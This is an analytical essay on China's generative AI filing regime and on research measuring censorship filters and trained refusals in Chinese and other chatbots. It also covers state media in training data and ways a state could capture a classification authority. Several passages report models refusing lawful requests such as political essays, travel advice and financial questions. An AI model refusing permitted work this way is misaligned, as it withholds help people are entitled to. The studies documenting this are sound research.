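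The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), in force since August of that year, appear to extend this system. In AGORA's English text, they apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Companies and research institutes that don't offer such services to the public are exempt. Providers must uphold "Core Socialist Values". If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must also carry out a security assessment and file under the 2022 procedure. The text contains no requirement to wait for approval.

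Two leading scholars disagree about whether the filing amounts to a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang reports that many companies only register their assessments with a local office and need no licence. Matt Sheehan reports that officials withhold acceptance until they are satisfied that a model is safe, which effectively makes the filing a licence. For *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk, the pseudonymous writer Bit Wise tried to settle the question in spring 2024 by interviewing several Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the process.

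The lawyers described two systems running side by side. The original filing is now close to a formality. For most generative AI products open to the public, officials also require a second procedure, the "large model filing", in which they test the model themselves. The lawyers disagreed about who starts this procedure and whether provincial offices do the testing, and they said the practice kept changing. But regulators who can keep a model offline until they approve of its answers are running a licensing system, so Sheehan's description fits chatbots better.

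### What a provider submits

For the large model filing, a company submits a security self-assessment, its user agreement, the rules its data labellers follow, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also creates accounts that the provincial cyberspace office can use to test the model before release. Some lawyers told Bit Wise that the regulator outsources this testing. The regulator doesn't publish what it tests, but everyone Bit Wise interviewed expected it to focus on the model's output.

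A national standard in force since November 2025 specifies how long the lists should be and what counts as a pass. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), a translation from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", including inciting subversion, harming the national image, and promoting terrorism or pornography. The other 23 concern discrimination, commercial misconduct, other people's rights, and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine.

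| What the company prepares | Minimum size | Pass mark | Minimum updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked keywords | 10,000 | None | Weekly |
| Test questions on all 31 risks | 2,000 | At least 90% of sampled answers free of the risks | Monthly |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | At least 95% refused | Monthly |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | At most 5% refused | Monthly |

The limit on refusals sets a maximum false-block rate, which neither Italy's Piracy Shield nor American takedown law does. Some of the questions must concern China's political system, beliefs and history, so a model can't pass by refusing to discuss politics at all.

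But the limit is weaker than it looks. Assessors need to sample only 300 of these questions, so a model can wrongly refuse 15 and still pass. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from the Slovak think tank CEIAS, adds that the companies most likely write the questions themselves and can choose ones that their models answer easily. Even if the true rate were 5%, an agent that needs 20 verdicts to finish a task would meet an average of one wrongful refusal per task.

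The keyword list pushes companies towards blocking more. The standard requires at least 10,000 keywords, including at least 200 for each of the eight core-values risks and 100 for each of nine kinds of discrimination. Those minimums add up to 2,500, and the company has to find the other 7,500 itself. A missing word might delay the launch, while an extra one does the company very little harm, the same imbalance that produces collateral censorship.

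It is unclear how strictly regulators apply the standard. Its number, GB/T 45654-2025, marks it as recommended rather than mandatory, but CEIAS describes the thresholds as conditions of approval. The introduction to CSET's translation expresses doubt that officials can enforce the more stringent parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so quickly.

A model that does badly doesn't formally fail. The company adjusts it and tries again, sometimes repeatedly, until the regulator accepts it or the company gives up. In the meantime, the company has no decision to appeal. Under the 2022 rules, it would at least have received a reason within 30 working days. The government publishes only the successes, so outsiders can't calculate a failure rate. In May 2024, the technology news outlet 36Kr counted 305 Chinese models, of which about 45% had registered. But academic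 institutions had developed 60 of them and may never have intended to release them.

### How approval passes down the supply chain

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed the filing and 955 applications had registered, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office* (2025) reported totals of 611 and 306 a year earlier, so filings doubled and registrations tripled. The figures leave out companies that applied and are still waiting, so they don't show that review has become easier.

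Registration is a less demanding process for applications that call a filed model instead of running their own. For example, a company that builds a travel assistant on another company's filed model registers it with the local cyberspace office. AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a commercial guide, says a company will probably need the full filing if it develops a model, changes a model's weights or runs an open-source model independently.

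The travel assistant must then show the name of its model and the filing or registration number, either in a prominent place or on its product page. An application built on a model that never filed has no number to show, so the regulator's decision about one model affects every product built on it. In September and October 2026, 224 applications registered through the lighter track, compared with 133 new filings through the full one.

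App stores help with enforcement. *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (解 and 赵, 2023), an analysis for the Chinese law firm Han Kun, reports that on 31 July 2023, two weeks before the interim measures took effect, one leading store announced the removal of nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT-related services. The store told the developers that they lacked the necessary permits. Like other intermediaries, app stores have good reason to be strict. According to SESEC, a European standards project in China, a December 2025 draft of China's rules on humanlike AI proposed a legal duty for app stores to verify providers' security assessments and filing status.

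### The closure of custom agents

Five government bodies published the final version of those rules on 10 April 2026, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins, and they took effect on 15 July. They apply to services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to offer continuing emotional interaction, according to City-Yuwa's Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that platforms must verify minors' identities, guard against addiction and review content rigorously.

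In early July, ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, two of China's biggest consumer AI apps, told users that their custom agents would close by 15 July. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns*, reports that users had built agents to serve as tutors, assistants, role-playing characters and companions, and that many protested at losing their conversations. Tencent had removed a similar feature in June. These agents were mostly chatbots with a fixed personality. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI platforms to remove persona chatbots* (2026), summarising a report by the Chinese magazine Caixin, distinguishes them from agents that shop, make bookings or automate work.

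Doubao told its users only that it was adjusting its product. An industry observer told Ma and Zhang that the companies probably wanted to comply with the rules, but also to spend less on features with limited commercial prospects. In *豆包、千问双双砍掉智能体功能，7月15日同步下线*, a report for the technology site DoNews, 杨 (2026) denies that the date was a coincidence and says that officials had already briefed the platforms on the new requirements. Unclear law may also have contributed. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, a Chinese law article, 董 and 汪 (2026) criticise the measures for defining concepts poorly and leaving the position of the regulated parties unclear. This is a serious problem for a platform whose users write the characters, because the platform may be held responsible for all of them.

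A purely commercial explanation is hard to believe, because two competitors are unlikely to lose interest in the same feature in the same week. But the rules didn't ban humanlike services, and one such service completed its filing in September or October. Most likely the companies had both commercial and regulatory reasons, because the feature earned too little to justify the cost of age checks and content review. According to a notice carried by Webull, the draft rules also required a security assessment when a platform launched such a function or passed one million registered users. The companies closed language tutors and general assistants along with the companions, although the rules exempt productivity tools. This looks like over-blocking that didn't require an official to reject an application.

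### Registers in Europe

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, provides for a public database of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores borrowers. Before putting most such systems on the market, the provider must register them, giving its own name, the system's purpose and the countries where the system is available. No official has to approve the entry. For most of these systems, the provider itself assesses whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and authorities can order it off the market later if it doesn't. Entries on policing, migration and border control go into a section that the public can't read, although people outside government have particular reason to watch those uses.

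Some governments also use registers to inform the public about their own algorithms, unlike China's system, in which companies report to the state. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened theirs in 2020, the Netherlands has a national one, and Britain expects central government departments to publish records of the algorithmic tools they use.

| Register | Who files | When | Can an official refuse? | What the public sees |
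|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's 2022 algorithm filing | Providers of services that could influence opinion | Within ten working days after launch | Only if the papers are incomplete | The filing number and a published description |
| China's large model filing | Providers of generative AI for the public | Before launch | In effect, by withholding acceptance | Successful filings only |
| EU database | Providers of most high-risk systems | Before sale | No | Most entries |
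| Government algorithm registers | Public bodies | Usually once a tool is in use | No | The published record |

### From filing to live control

A state that wanted to check agents' actions as they happen would need to know which companies to connect, how to punish those that refused, and which rules to apply. China's filing system meets these needs with a list of providers, the power to keep a service offline or suspend it, and a written standard that lists 31 risks. This is the basis for arguing that filing prepares the way for live control. Some of the tools for live control also exist. Under the standard, providers are to screen what users type and suspend those who repeatedly enter prohibited material. A model that runs on a phone must have a security module that checks its output against a keyword list, downloads new keywords when the phone is online, and keeps logs that can be uploaded.

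Each provider applies its own keywords and classifiers, so China would still have to build a shared classification authority that returns verdicts. It would also have to require agents by law to consult that authority before acting. This could be a short amendment to the standard, since companies already have to show that they screen inputs. The rules would need to be extended too, because the 31 risks concern training data and generated content and don't cover whether an agent's principal may drop a supplier or hire a hall for a meeting. Finally, the authority would have to see individual queries. Providers must now report illegal content and cooperate with inspections, but they don't send the regulator every request.

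The volume of queries would be large but probably manageable. China has more than 700 million generative AI users, according to China Daily's *AI focus shifts to application and regulation* (2026). One query per user per day would average about 8,100 a second, and an automated classifier would have to answer nearly all of them.

It is less clear that the Chinese government would want such a system, because the present one already provides much of the same control. Companies pay for the filtering and take the blame for its mistakes. They must update their keywords at least weekly, so a newly forbidden topic could disappear from every filed service within days. A live authority would cut that delay to seconds, make the verdicts uniform and let the state see who had asked for what, but it would also make officials responsible for every wrong answer and outage.

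Recent Chinese policy offers mixed evidence of a move toward live control of agents by the authorities. In June 2026 Shanghai's internet office announced that more than 14,000 non-compliant agents, some of which had facilitated sports gambling, had been removed from platforms, so approval before release has not been enough for the authorities. But according to Ma and Zhang, national guidelines issued in May give users the right to veto an agent's decisions and do not mention an outside authority. China's filing system is useful for live control because approval depends on a model's output, whereas the EU database would give a censor little more than a list of companies.

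Supporters of filing can point to real gains in accountability. Sheehan and Du, in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, treat the Chinese registry as an early attempt to address a question all governments will face about whether regulators can understand algorithms well enough to keep them within acceptable bounds. The 2022 rules forbid platforms from charging customers unreasonably different prices and require platforms that assign work to protect workers' pay and rest. Officials can't enforce those duties without knowing which company runs which algorithm. The current standard also requires a complaints channel and a convenient way for users to keep what they type out of training, such as a setting within four clicks of the main screen.

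These gains depend on the regulator using its knowledge for the public's benefit, and the public can't easily check whether it does. People can look up a service's filing number, but they can't see the blocked keywords, the test results or the unsuccessful applications. Researchers needed a leaked blocklist to measure Piracy Shield's mistakes, and those who study Chinese AI services have to infer the blocked subjects from the services' answers. Publishing each rejection with reasons would give companies something to contest without reducing what the regulator learns.

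## What Chinese AI services block and refuse

Researchers infer what Chinese AI services block by asking them about forbidden subjects and recording the responses. When a service withholds an answer, either a filter outside the model has stopped the exchange or the model itself has declined because of its training. The difference matters for norm checks because an outside filter, which works much like a compliance layer, affects only people who use one company's service, whereas trained refusals are present in every copy of the model.

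### Filters outside the model

*Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a March 2025 search for filters at five services: Baidu's chatbot, DeepSeek, ByteDance's Doubao, Moonshot AI's Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen. Three experts on Chinese information controls helped the researchers choose 80 questions likely to trigger censorship. They wrote each question in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, making 240 versions. A program typed every version into each service's website five times, starting a new chat each time.

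Users often can't tell from the screen which part of a service refused a request, so the researchers decrypted the traffic between their own browser and the company's servers and compared it with what the page displayed. In one case, they asked Qwen who leads China. The server sent the model's complete answer, which named Xi Jinping, but a filter blocked it and the page showed only a warning about inappropriate content.

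All five services filter both questions and answers. An input filter checks the question first. If the question passes, the service may search the web. Baidu's chatbot sometimes stopped before or after the search results arrived, while DeepSeek and Kimi sometimes stopped only after. The model then writes its answer, which the server sends piece by piece while an output filter checks it. If the filter blocks the answer, an error message may replace text already on the screen. Baidu's chatbot instead sends the whole answer but displays only part of it, sometimes a single word.

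If the input filter on DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi or Doubao blocked a question once, it blocked it in all five runs. When asked in Chinese, all four blocked a question about Tiananmen Square in 1989 and another about "May 35th", a coded way of writing June 4, the date of the crackdown there. Output filters were much less consistent. They blocked 349 questions at least once, counting languages and services separately, but only 29 of those in every run. An input filter checks the same words each time, but the model writes a new answer in each run, and only some answers contain something the output filter blocks.

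| Service | Blocked at least once in English (of 80) | In simplified Chinese (of 80) | In traditional Chinese (of 80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | 59 | 61 | 66 |
| Kimi | 37 | 39 | 41 |
| DeepSeek | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| Qwen | 16 | 24 | 22 |
| Doubao | 3 | 5 | 6 |

Counting a question as blocked if it failed even once makes an inconsistent filter look stricter than it is. Baidu's chatbot blocked 78% of the 240 question versions at least once, but only 42% of all attempts (504 of 1,200). The researchers chose questions that would provoke a block, so neither figure measures how often the chatbot wrongly blocks questions in ordinary use. Some of the questions were still harmless. Kimi's input filter stopped "Who is the leader of China?" in simplified Chinese, and DeepSeek's output filter often removed the answer.

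All five companies operate under the same national rules, yet Baidu's chatbot blocked 13 times as many questions as Doubao did. The companies evidently decide much of the detail themselves. Their filters also affect people outside China. In smaller tests from Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, input blocking was just as consistent.

An agent that reads the web may trigger these filters more often than a person who asks a simple question. DeepSeek answered 22% of the time after completing a web search, compared with 88% when it skipped the search. The kinds of questions that led it to search may explain part of that gap. But a search also brings in foreign coverage of Chinese politics, which makes the answer more likely to contain something the filter blocks.

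Ordinary business work can trigger a filter in the same way. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) tested eight models from Chinese providers on purely financial questions. Content filters caused 18 lasting refusals in 23,736 attempts, or 0.08%, mostly because the source text mentioned Chinese political leaders. Runs through Kimi's native interface produced refusals on 20 questions. Eight concerned the Chinese liquor company Kweichow Moutai, and six concerned Nintendo, whose annual report contained nothing politically sensitive. Despite the low overall rate, an analyst whose agent covers Moutai would run into refusals repeatedly.

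### Refusals learned in training

Ablove and colleagues also saw short refusals that the models had written themselves, including 36 from DeepSeek, compared with 230 blocks by its filters. On average, a question that drew such a refusal did so in only about three of five runs. Training sometimes changed an answer's content too. When the researchers asked Qwen five times why China had dismissed its foreign minister Qin Gang, one answer called the change a normal rotation of officials, and the other four mentioned reports of an extramarital affair.

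The study was designed to find filters, so these observations were incidental, but they suggest why companies use both methods. A trained model is too unpredictable for a company that has to keep certain subjects out of every answer. A filter is more dependable but easier to notice, because users can see text disappear, whereas someone who received only the "normal rotation" answer would have had no sign that anything was missing.

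Running a model without its maker's filters is the best way to isolate the refusals it learned in training. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Naseh and colleagues, who found that DeepSeek's R1 model resists political questions in several languages. Smaller models that developers trained on R1's outputs do the same, and a filter on DeepSeek's servers could not cause that.

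The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, ran a second test in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). It reached ten models through Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms, with the platforms' content filters switched off, and asked for protest flyers and satirical poems about leaders and governments in ten countries. Five of those countries, including China, actively punish such criticism. For those five, DeepSeek's R1 refused 30% of the requests and its V3 refused 35%. A developer who runs a Chinese model on another platform can therefore avoid the company's filters, but the model may still refuse requests because of its training. However, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick also refused 30%, so refusals of this kind don't have to come from Chinese regulation.

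Determined users can often get around these restrictions, which make forbidden answers harder to obtain without making them unavailable.

### 145 questions about Chinese politics

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, compared four Chinese models (BaiChuan, ChatGLM and Baidu's Ernie Bot from 2023, and DeepSeek from 2025) with five others, all versions of Meta's Llama 2 or OpenAI's GPT. The 145 questions came from events that China had censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. They asked nearly every model each question in 100 separate conversations.

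When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The other five models refused between 0% and 2.8%. Pan and Xu also counted answers that were completely inaccurate, meaning they left out the key facts. DeepSeek gave such answers about 22% of the time, but BaiChuan and ChatGLM did so about 8% of the time, within the 6% to 10% range of the non-Chinese models. The automated scoring agreed with human judges in 83% of cases, so small differences in accuracy mean little.

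One model's inaccurate answer cast doubt on whether Wei Jingsheng was a democracy activist. Another model described China's internet controls without mentioning the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites. A third misidentified Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. A model trained on little text about Liu could produce such a biography without anyone intending it to, so false answers are weaker evidence of censorship than refusals.

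Pan and Xu considered several innocent explanations for the gap in refusals. Chinese models might have learned from Chinese text from which decades of censorship had already removed material. In that case, they should refuse much less in English. They refused only somewhat less, and the difference between languages was smaller than the difference between Chinese and other models. Weaker technology or different commercial aims should also produce a gap on harmless topics, but the gap narrowed considerably on the 30 least sensitive questions.

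The timing is weak evidence that regulation causes the refusals. Pan and Xu tested a version of ChatGLM that predated the August 2023 rules on generative AI, and it refused far less than the Chinese models released later. But this is only one model, and its academic origins may also explain why it refused less.

People can run into these refusals without asking about politics. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, it declined, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong.

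### Organising compared with criticism

A high refusal rate doesn't show which political activities a company restricts most. King, Pan and Roberts found in 2013 that Chinese social media censors left up a lot of harsh criticism but removed posts that could bring people together to act. A government has reason to make that distinction because it can learn from complaints where officials are failing, while a crowd can threaten its rule.

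Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested whether AI models make the same distinction. They wrote 216 lawful, peaceful political requests on 18 topics such as pensions and election procedures. In one, a citizen wants help organising a sit-in in Hangzhou and Tianjin against the Chinese government's data-collection programme. A matching request is set in Brussels and Antwerp and names the Belgian government, and another is set in invented towns. In other versions, the citizen supports the programme, or wants help with a personal essay instead of a sit-in.

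Four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) refused 86.1% of the requests about China, 24.0% of those about a foreign country and 28.5% of those about invented places. Kimi offered a practical framework for a petition in Canada, but for Chinese cities it pointed the user to official channels. The requests differed only in the names, so general caution can't explain the gap.

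The next table gives the four models' refusal rates in English by type of request, with all three settings combined.

| Request | Supports the government | Opposes the government |
|---|---|---|
| Writing alone | 23.6% | 41.7% |
| Organising other people | 53.7% | 65.7% |

On average, the refusal rate rose by 27.1 percentage points when a request involved organising people and by 15.0 when it opposed the government. The models refused more than half of the requests to organise people in *support* of the government, a higher rate than for requests to criticise it without organising anyone. A rule against criticising the government would not by itself explain this result.

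The averages conceal large differences between the models, however.

| Model | Refusals about China | Refusals about a foreign country | Effect of organising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 98.6% | 61.1% | +49 points |
| DeepSeek | 90.3% | 11.1% | −2 points |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 70.8% | 12.5% | +42 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | 84.7% | 11.1% | +19 points |

All four models refused far more often when the subject was China. The increase in refusals for organising came mainly from Doubao and Qwen, while DeepSeek refused essays about as often as sit-ins. Organising also raised refusals by about 8 points for non-political events such as a charity book drive. It is uncertain whether the effect is larger for political organising, because the p-value is 0.037 by one method and 0.26 by another that accounts for there being only four models.

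Doubao was the most permissive service in the tests by Ablove and colleagues but the strictest in those by Liu and colleagues. This could be because Doubao relies more on training than on filters, but the two studies also used different versions and very different requests. Liu and colleagues counted blocks by a company's filter together with the model's own refusals, so their results can't show which explanation is right.

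The results also depend on the language. In Chinese, organising had almost the same effect as in English, but the gap between requests about China and those about foreign countries was 18 points instead of 62, partly because the models evaded more requests instead of openly refusing them. Evasive or heavily qualified answers made up 23% of responses to political requests in Chinese, compared with 2% in English. Counting these answers as failures to help widens the Chinese-language gap to 32 points. Audits that compare paired requests would therefore miss a lot if they counted only open refusals. The Chinese-language coding is still preliminary.

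### How delegated censorship becomes broader

The most important result for norm checks is the 41.7% refusal rate for criticism that does not try to organise people. This figure combines all three settings, so the rate for criticism of the Chinese government is probably well above 42%. The same models refused only about 4% of comparable non-political writing tasks.

Liu and colleagues tested whether the models can tell an essay from a call to assemble by showing them the same requests in Chinese and asking only whether each one involved organising people. DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi correctly labelled 95.2% of the political requests that organised nobody. These three models had earlier refused 20.6% of the requests that they now labelled as organising nobody, ranging from 7.9% for Kimi to 35.1% for DeepSeek. The refusal figure is provisional because the labels were in Chinese and the refusals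 in English. Doubao's results aren't comparable because it refused to classify most of the requests to organise in China.

The models can therefore draw the distinction, but they often don't apply it when they refuse. Liu and colleagues suggest that this may happen because the state delegates censorship to companies. A state that censors directly can tolerate some criticism because it learns from it. A company gains nothing from that information and could lose its permission to operate over one forbidden answer, so it has the usual reasons for collateral censorship. Its censorship can be broader than the state's own and less useful to the rulers, who no longer hear the complaints.

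This account depends on what the state wants. The evidence that Chinese censors tolerate criticism comes from social media more than a decade ago, and officials may want stricter control of AI. The national standard lists harming the national image as a risk, which could cover a lot of criticism. If regulators interpret it that broadly, the companies are following instructions. But the standard's 5% limit on wrongful refusals suggests that regulators don't want models to refuse everything political.

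Liu and colleagues leave two other explanations open. Safety training against other harms may have made the models more likely to refuse anything that looks sensitive, or the training data may have influenced the refusals. The first can't be the whole explanation, since the models would then also have refused requests involving the sit-in in Brussels much more often.

A government that delegated norm checks to companies could run into the same problem. Even if it wrote a narrow rule against organising unlawful assemblies, and the companies used a classifier that could apply the rule correctly, they could still choose to block ordinary criticism as well, because they lose very little when they wrongly block an essay.

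### Other possible causes

None of these studies shows that regulation caused the refusals. Chinese and American models are subject to different laws, but they also differ in their training data, design and commercial aims. The tests that changed place names show that the Chinese models treat China differently, but they don't show why.

The broader comparison by country of origin is also weak. Liu and colleagues gave four Chinese and four American models 58 harmful political requests, such as help with manipulating an election, and 58 non-political requests of similar severity. The gap in refusals between Chinese and American models was 18.4 points larger for the political requests. But about a quarter of the 70 ways to divide the eight models into two groups of four produce a difference at least that large (p = 0.243). Leaving out GPT-4o and Gemini 3.5 Flash reduces the difference to −0.9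 points, so whether Chinese models as a group appear especially restrictive about political harms depends heavily on which American models they are compared with.

American models also refused more requests about China in the place-name experiment, 22.9% compared with none of the requests about foreign countries. They refused 15.0% of requests to organise people and 0.5% of requests to write alone. Both tendencies are weaker than in the Chinese models, and no Chinese filing rule required them.

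The Oversight Board found something similar across more countries. The ten models it tested, mostly American, refused 34% of requests for flyers and poems critical of five restrictive countries, and 14% for five freer ones. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused 59% of requests about the restrictive countries and 16% about the freer ones, while xAI's Grok 4 Fast refused none in either group. Most models refused protest flyers more often than poems. The Board sent its requests from Australia, where none of those countries' restrictive laws applied, and it warned of "censorship-by-proxy", whether or not the companies intended it.

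The Board could not determine why the models refused. Some cited local laws or the danger to protesters, but a model's explanation of its own refusal is not reliable evidence of the cause. A company might reasonably want its model to warn someone planning a protest in Saudi Arabia, but the models could have written the flyer and added the warning.

### State media in training data

A government can also influence what a model writes without causing any refusals. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched CulturaX, a large public collection of web text for training models, for material that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found long matching passages in more than 3.1 million of its Chinese-language documents, or 1.64%. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3%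 to 24%, depending on the name. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so removing those sites from the training data would leave most of the material in place.

Companies don't disclose their training data, so in 2023 and 2024 the researchers tested commercial models indirectly. They gave each model the first ten words of distinctive state-media phrases and asked it to supply the next ten. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed between 3% and nearly 10% of the phrases correctly, which suggests that the text was in their training data. Messing, a co-author, later found that newer models complete the phrases at substantially higher rates.

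To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the researchers further trained Llama 2, whose original training included little Chinese, on different sets of Chinese documents. After 6,400 state-scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news and ordinary Chinese web text had weaker effects. After 64,000 scripted articles, the model answered that China was not an autocracy, while the original model had answered that it was. This experiment provides causal evidence for one small model, but commercial training may work differently.

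The commercial models showed the pattern that such an effect would produce. Human judges compared GPT-3.5's Chinese and English answers to the same questions about China, without knowing which language each answer came from. They found the Chinese version more favourable to the government 75% of the time. For questions about other subjects, they picked the Chinese version about half the time, as expected by chance. Across 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within the country, models also tended to give more favourable answers in the local language where the press was less free. Cultural differences could explain part of this, and Waight and colleagues base their conclusion on all the studies together.

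Censorship can also bias models that learn from the text left after deletions and self-censorship. In *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025) found signs of this bias in every model they tested.

Waight and colleagues believe that the influence so far has been indirect and unintentional, but warn that governments now have more reason to publish text with AI training in mind. A classification authority would use a language model to predict what a jury would decide, and that model could favour a government's view of a disputed norm even if the authority were independent and had no blocklist.

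## How a state could take control of the authority

Influencing what AI models learn from public text is slow and hard to steer. A government could get quicker results by controlling the classification authority. State capture is a government's control of an authority for its own ends, through law or pressure.

A state can also direct an authority without capturing it. Suppose a legislature forbids buying from companies that a court has convicted of using forced labour, and requires purchasing agents to check a register of those companies. This is ordinary public control, because the rule is public, it applies to the government's friends as well as its opponents, and a company can ask a court to correct a mistaken entry. If a minister then adds an unconvicted company to the register because its owner finances the opposition, the government has captured the register without changing the law.

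Outsiders can test for this kind of capture by submitting the same query twice, with the politics reversed the second time. If the authority stops retailers from dropping a supplier who supports the mayor but lets them drop one who opposes her, it isn't applying a neutral rule. The test would miss a law that bans all criticism of officials, because the verdict would be the same whoever asked. Such a law is still a form of capture because it serves the government's own ends, and the treaty conditions for restricting expression are a better test for it.

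The routes to capture differ most in how many people would notice.

| Route | What the state must do | Who would notice | What law limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute or order | Pass a law or issue an order that fixes verdicts | Everyone, unless the order is secret | Constitutional and human rights review |
| Appointments and funding | Choose the members or control the budget | Members, staff and the press | Fixed terms and independence rules, where they exist |
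| Accreditation | Decide whose verdicts count | Authorities that lose recognition | Judicial review of the decision |
| Threats of liability | Penalise providers that ignore a notice | The provider, but often not the user | Rules on who may send notices and on what grounds |
| Informal pressure | Write, telephone or threaten | Often only the recipient | In the US, the First Amendment's ban on coercion |
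| Procurement | Put conditions in government contracts | Bidders and anyone who reads the contract terms | Limits on using public money to control other speech |

### Law, appointments and accreditation

China's filing regime already provides much of what a statute to take control of the authority would need. A government needs a majority to pass such a statute, and the press can read the bill beforehand. Orders under an existing law attract less attention. Section 69A of India's Information Technology Act lets the central government block websites, and its rules require officials to keep the requests confidential. Verfassungsblog (2026) describes how the government blocked a satirical website without giving its owner a hearing or a copy of the order. The Delhi High Court later made the government hand over the order and hold a hearing.

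Taking control through appointments is slower, but the appointees can outlast the government that chose them. Under a 2010 law, Hungary's parliament elected the five members of its Media Council to nine-year terms by a two-thirds majority. The governing party, Fidesz, had two-thirds of the seats, so it filled all five places with its own nominees without the compromise that a supermajority rule is meant to force. In 2021 Klubrádió, a station critical of the government, lost its frequency after the Council refused to renew its licence, citing administrative breaches. EU law requires media regulators to be independent of government and to have adequate budgets, but a classification authority might not count as one.

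A state could also interfere less visibly by controlling who serves on the juries. Suppose the public is evenly divided over whether a certain form of protest is acceptable, and the officials who assemble the juries quietly reject one in four of the people who would allow it. About 57% of the remaining pool would prohibit the protest, and a jury of 11 that decides by majority would prohibit it 69% of the time. A program that always returns the more likely verdict would tell every agent that the protest is prohibited, even though the juries themselves would show only a moderate lean.

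Accreditation lets a state influence private authorities without running one. American university accreditors are private bodies, but students can use federal loans and grants only at institutions whose accreditor the Education Department recognises. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the department to use that power against accreditors whose diversity standards the administration considered discriminatory. A state could do the same with norm checks by giving a safe harbour only to providers that consult a recognised authority. The state would never have to rule on a petition, because authorities that wanted to keep their recognition would work out which verdicts could put it at risk.

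### India's Sahyog portal

Sahyog, a portal that Indian officials use to tell platforms to remove material, is the largest working example of control through liability. Section 79 of the Information Technology Act protects intermediaries from liability for what their users post. Under Section 79(3)(b), an intermediary loses that protection if it leaves unlawful material up after the government or its agency has notified it. According to *Improvement in CSAM Reporting Under Sahyog Platform* (2025), a reply to parliament by India's electronics and IT ministry (MeitY), Sahyog sends these notices automatically. An official still decides whether a post is unlawful. The portal, which the home ministry's cybercrime centre developed, also tracks the platform's response.

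The Wire (2026) obtained the portal's unpublished user manual. A platform that receives a notice can ask for more evidence or explain why it won't comply, but the official decides whether to accept the explanation. If the official rejects it, the platform may have to answer a formal demand for its reasons and can then lose its safe harbour. The manual provides for no independent review, and nobody has to tell the author. A dashboard shows the number of requests and their outcomes, but only to the agencies and companies involved.

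Police sub-inspectors in India could once send takedown notices, according to Storyboard18. MeitY's *Government notifies amendments to Rule 3(1)(d) of the IT Rules, 2021* (2025) sets out the stricter rules that took effect on 15 November 2025. The sender must now generally be a Joint Secretary (a senior civil servant) or a specially authorised police officer ranked Deputy Inspector General or higher. The sender must cite the law, describe the unlawful act and give the exact web address. A Secretary, who ranks above a Joint Secretary, must review all notices every month.

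These are real improvements, but the reviewer works for the government that sent the notices and has a lot to read. *Govt sought removal of 2.44 lakh URLs in five months* (Mishra, 2026) reports that authorities sent platforms about 298,000 web addresses between March and July 2026, and that 82% came from the states. The states' share averages about 1,360 addresses a month for each of India's 28 states and eight territories. Platforms also have little time to object, because the government cut their deadline from 36 hours to three in February 2026.

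#### The dispute over Sections 69A and 79

X, formerly Twitter, refused to join Sahyog and challenged it in the Karnataka High Court. The company argued that the government may order blocking only under Section 69A. That section allows blocking only on narrow grounds, such as national security and public order. A committee examines each request, the platform can respond, and the order must give reasons. In *Shreya Singhal* (2015), the Supreme Court upheld Section 69A because of these safeguards. Section 79(3)(b) has none of them. X argued that it only describes when an intermediary loses its immunity and gives officials no power to block anything.

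The government agreed that only Section 69A allows binding orders and described Sahyog as an administrative channel. This is a reasonable reading of the statute, but a platform that could lose its safe harbour over one post has nearly as much reason to comply with a Sahyog notice as with a binding order.

Justice M. Nagaprasanna dismissed X's petition on 24 September 2025. According to SFLC.in, an Indian digital rights group, he held that X can't rely on the constitution's guarantee of free speech because it protects citizens and X is an American company. He also reasoned that *Shreya Singhal* dealt with the 2011 intermediary rules, which the government replaced in 2021. He found that Section 79 can operate separately from Section 69A, because the "rigamarole of procedure" under Section 69A would let unlawful posts do damage before they were blocked. The Leaflet's *An exhaustive takedown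 of Karnataka HC’s decision upholding Sahyog portal* quotes him calling the portal "an instrument of public good".

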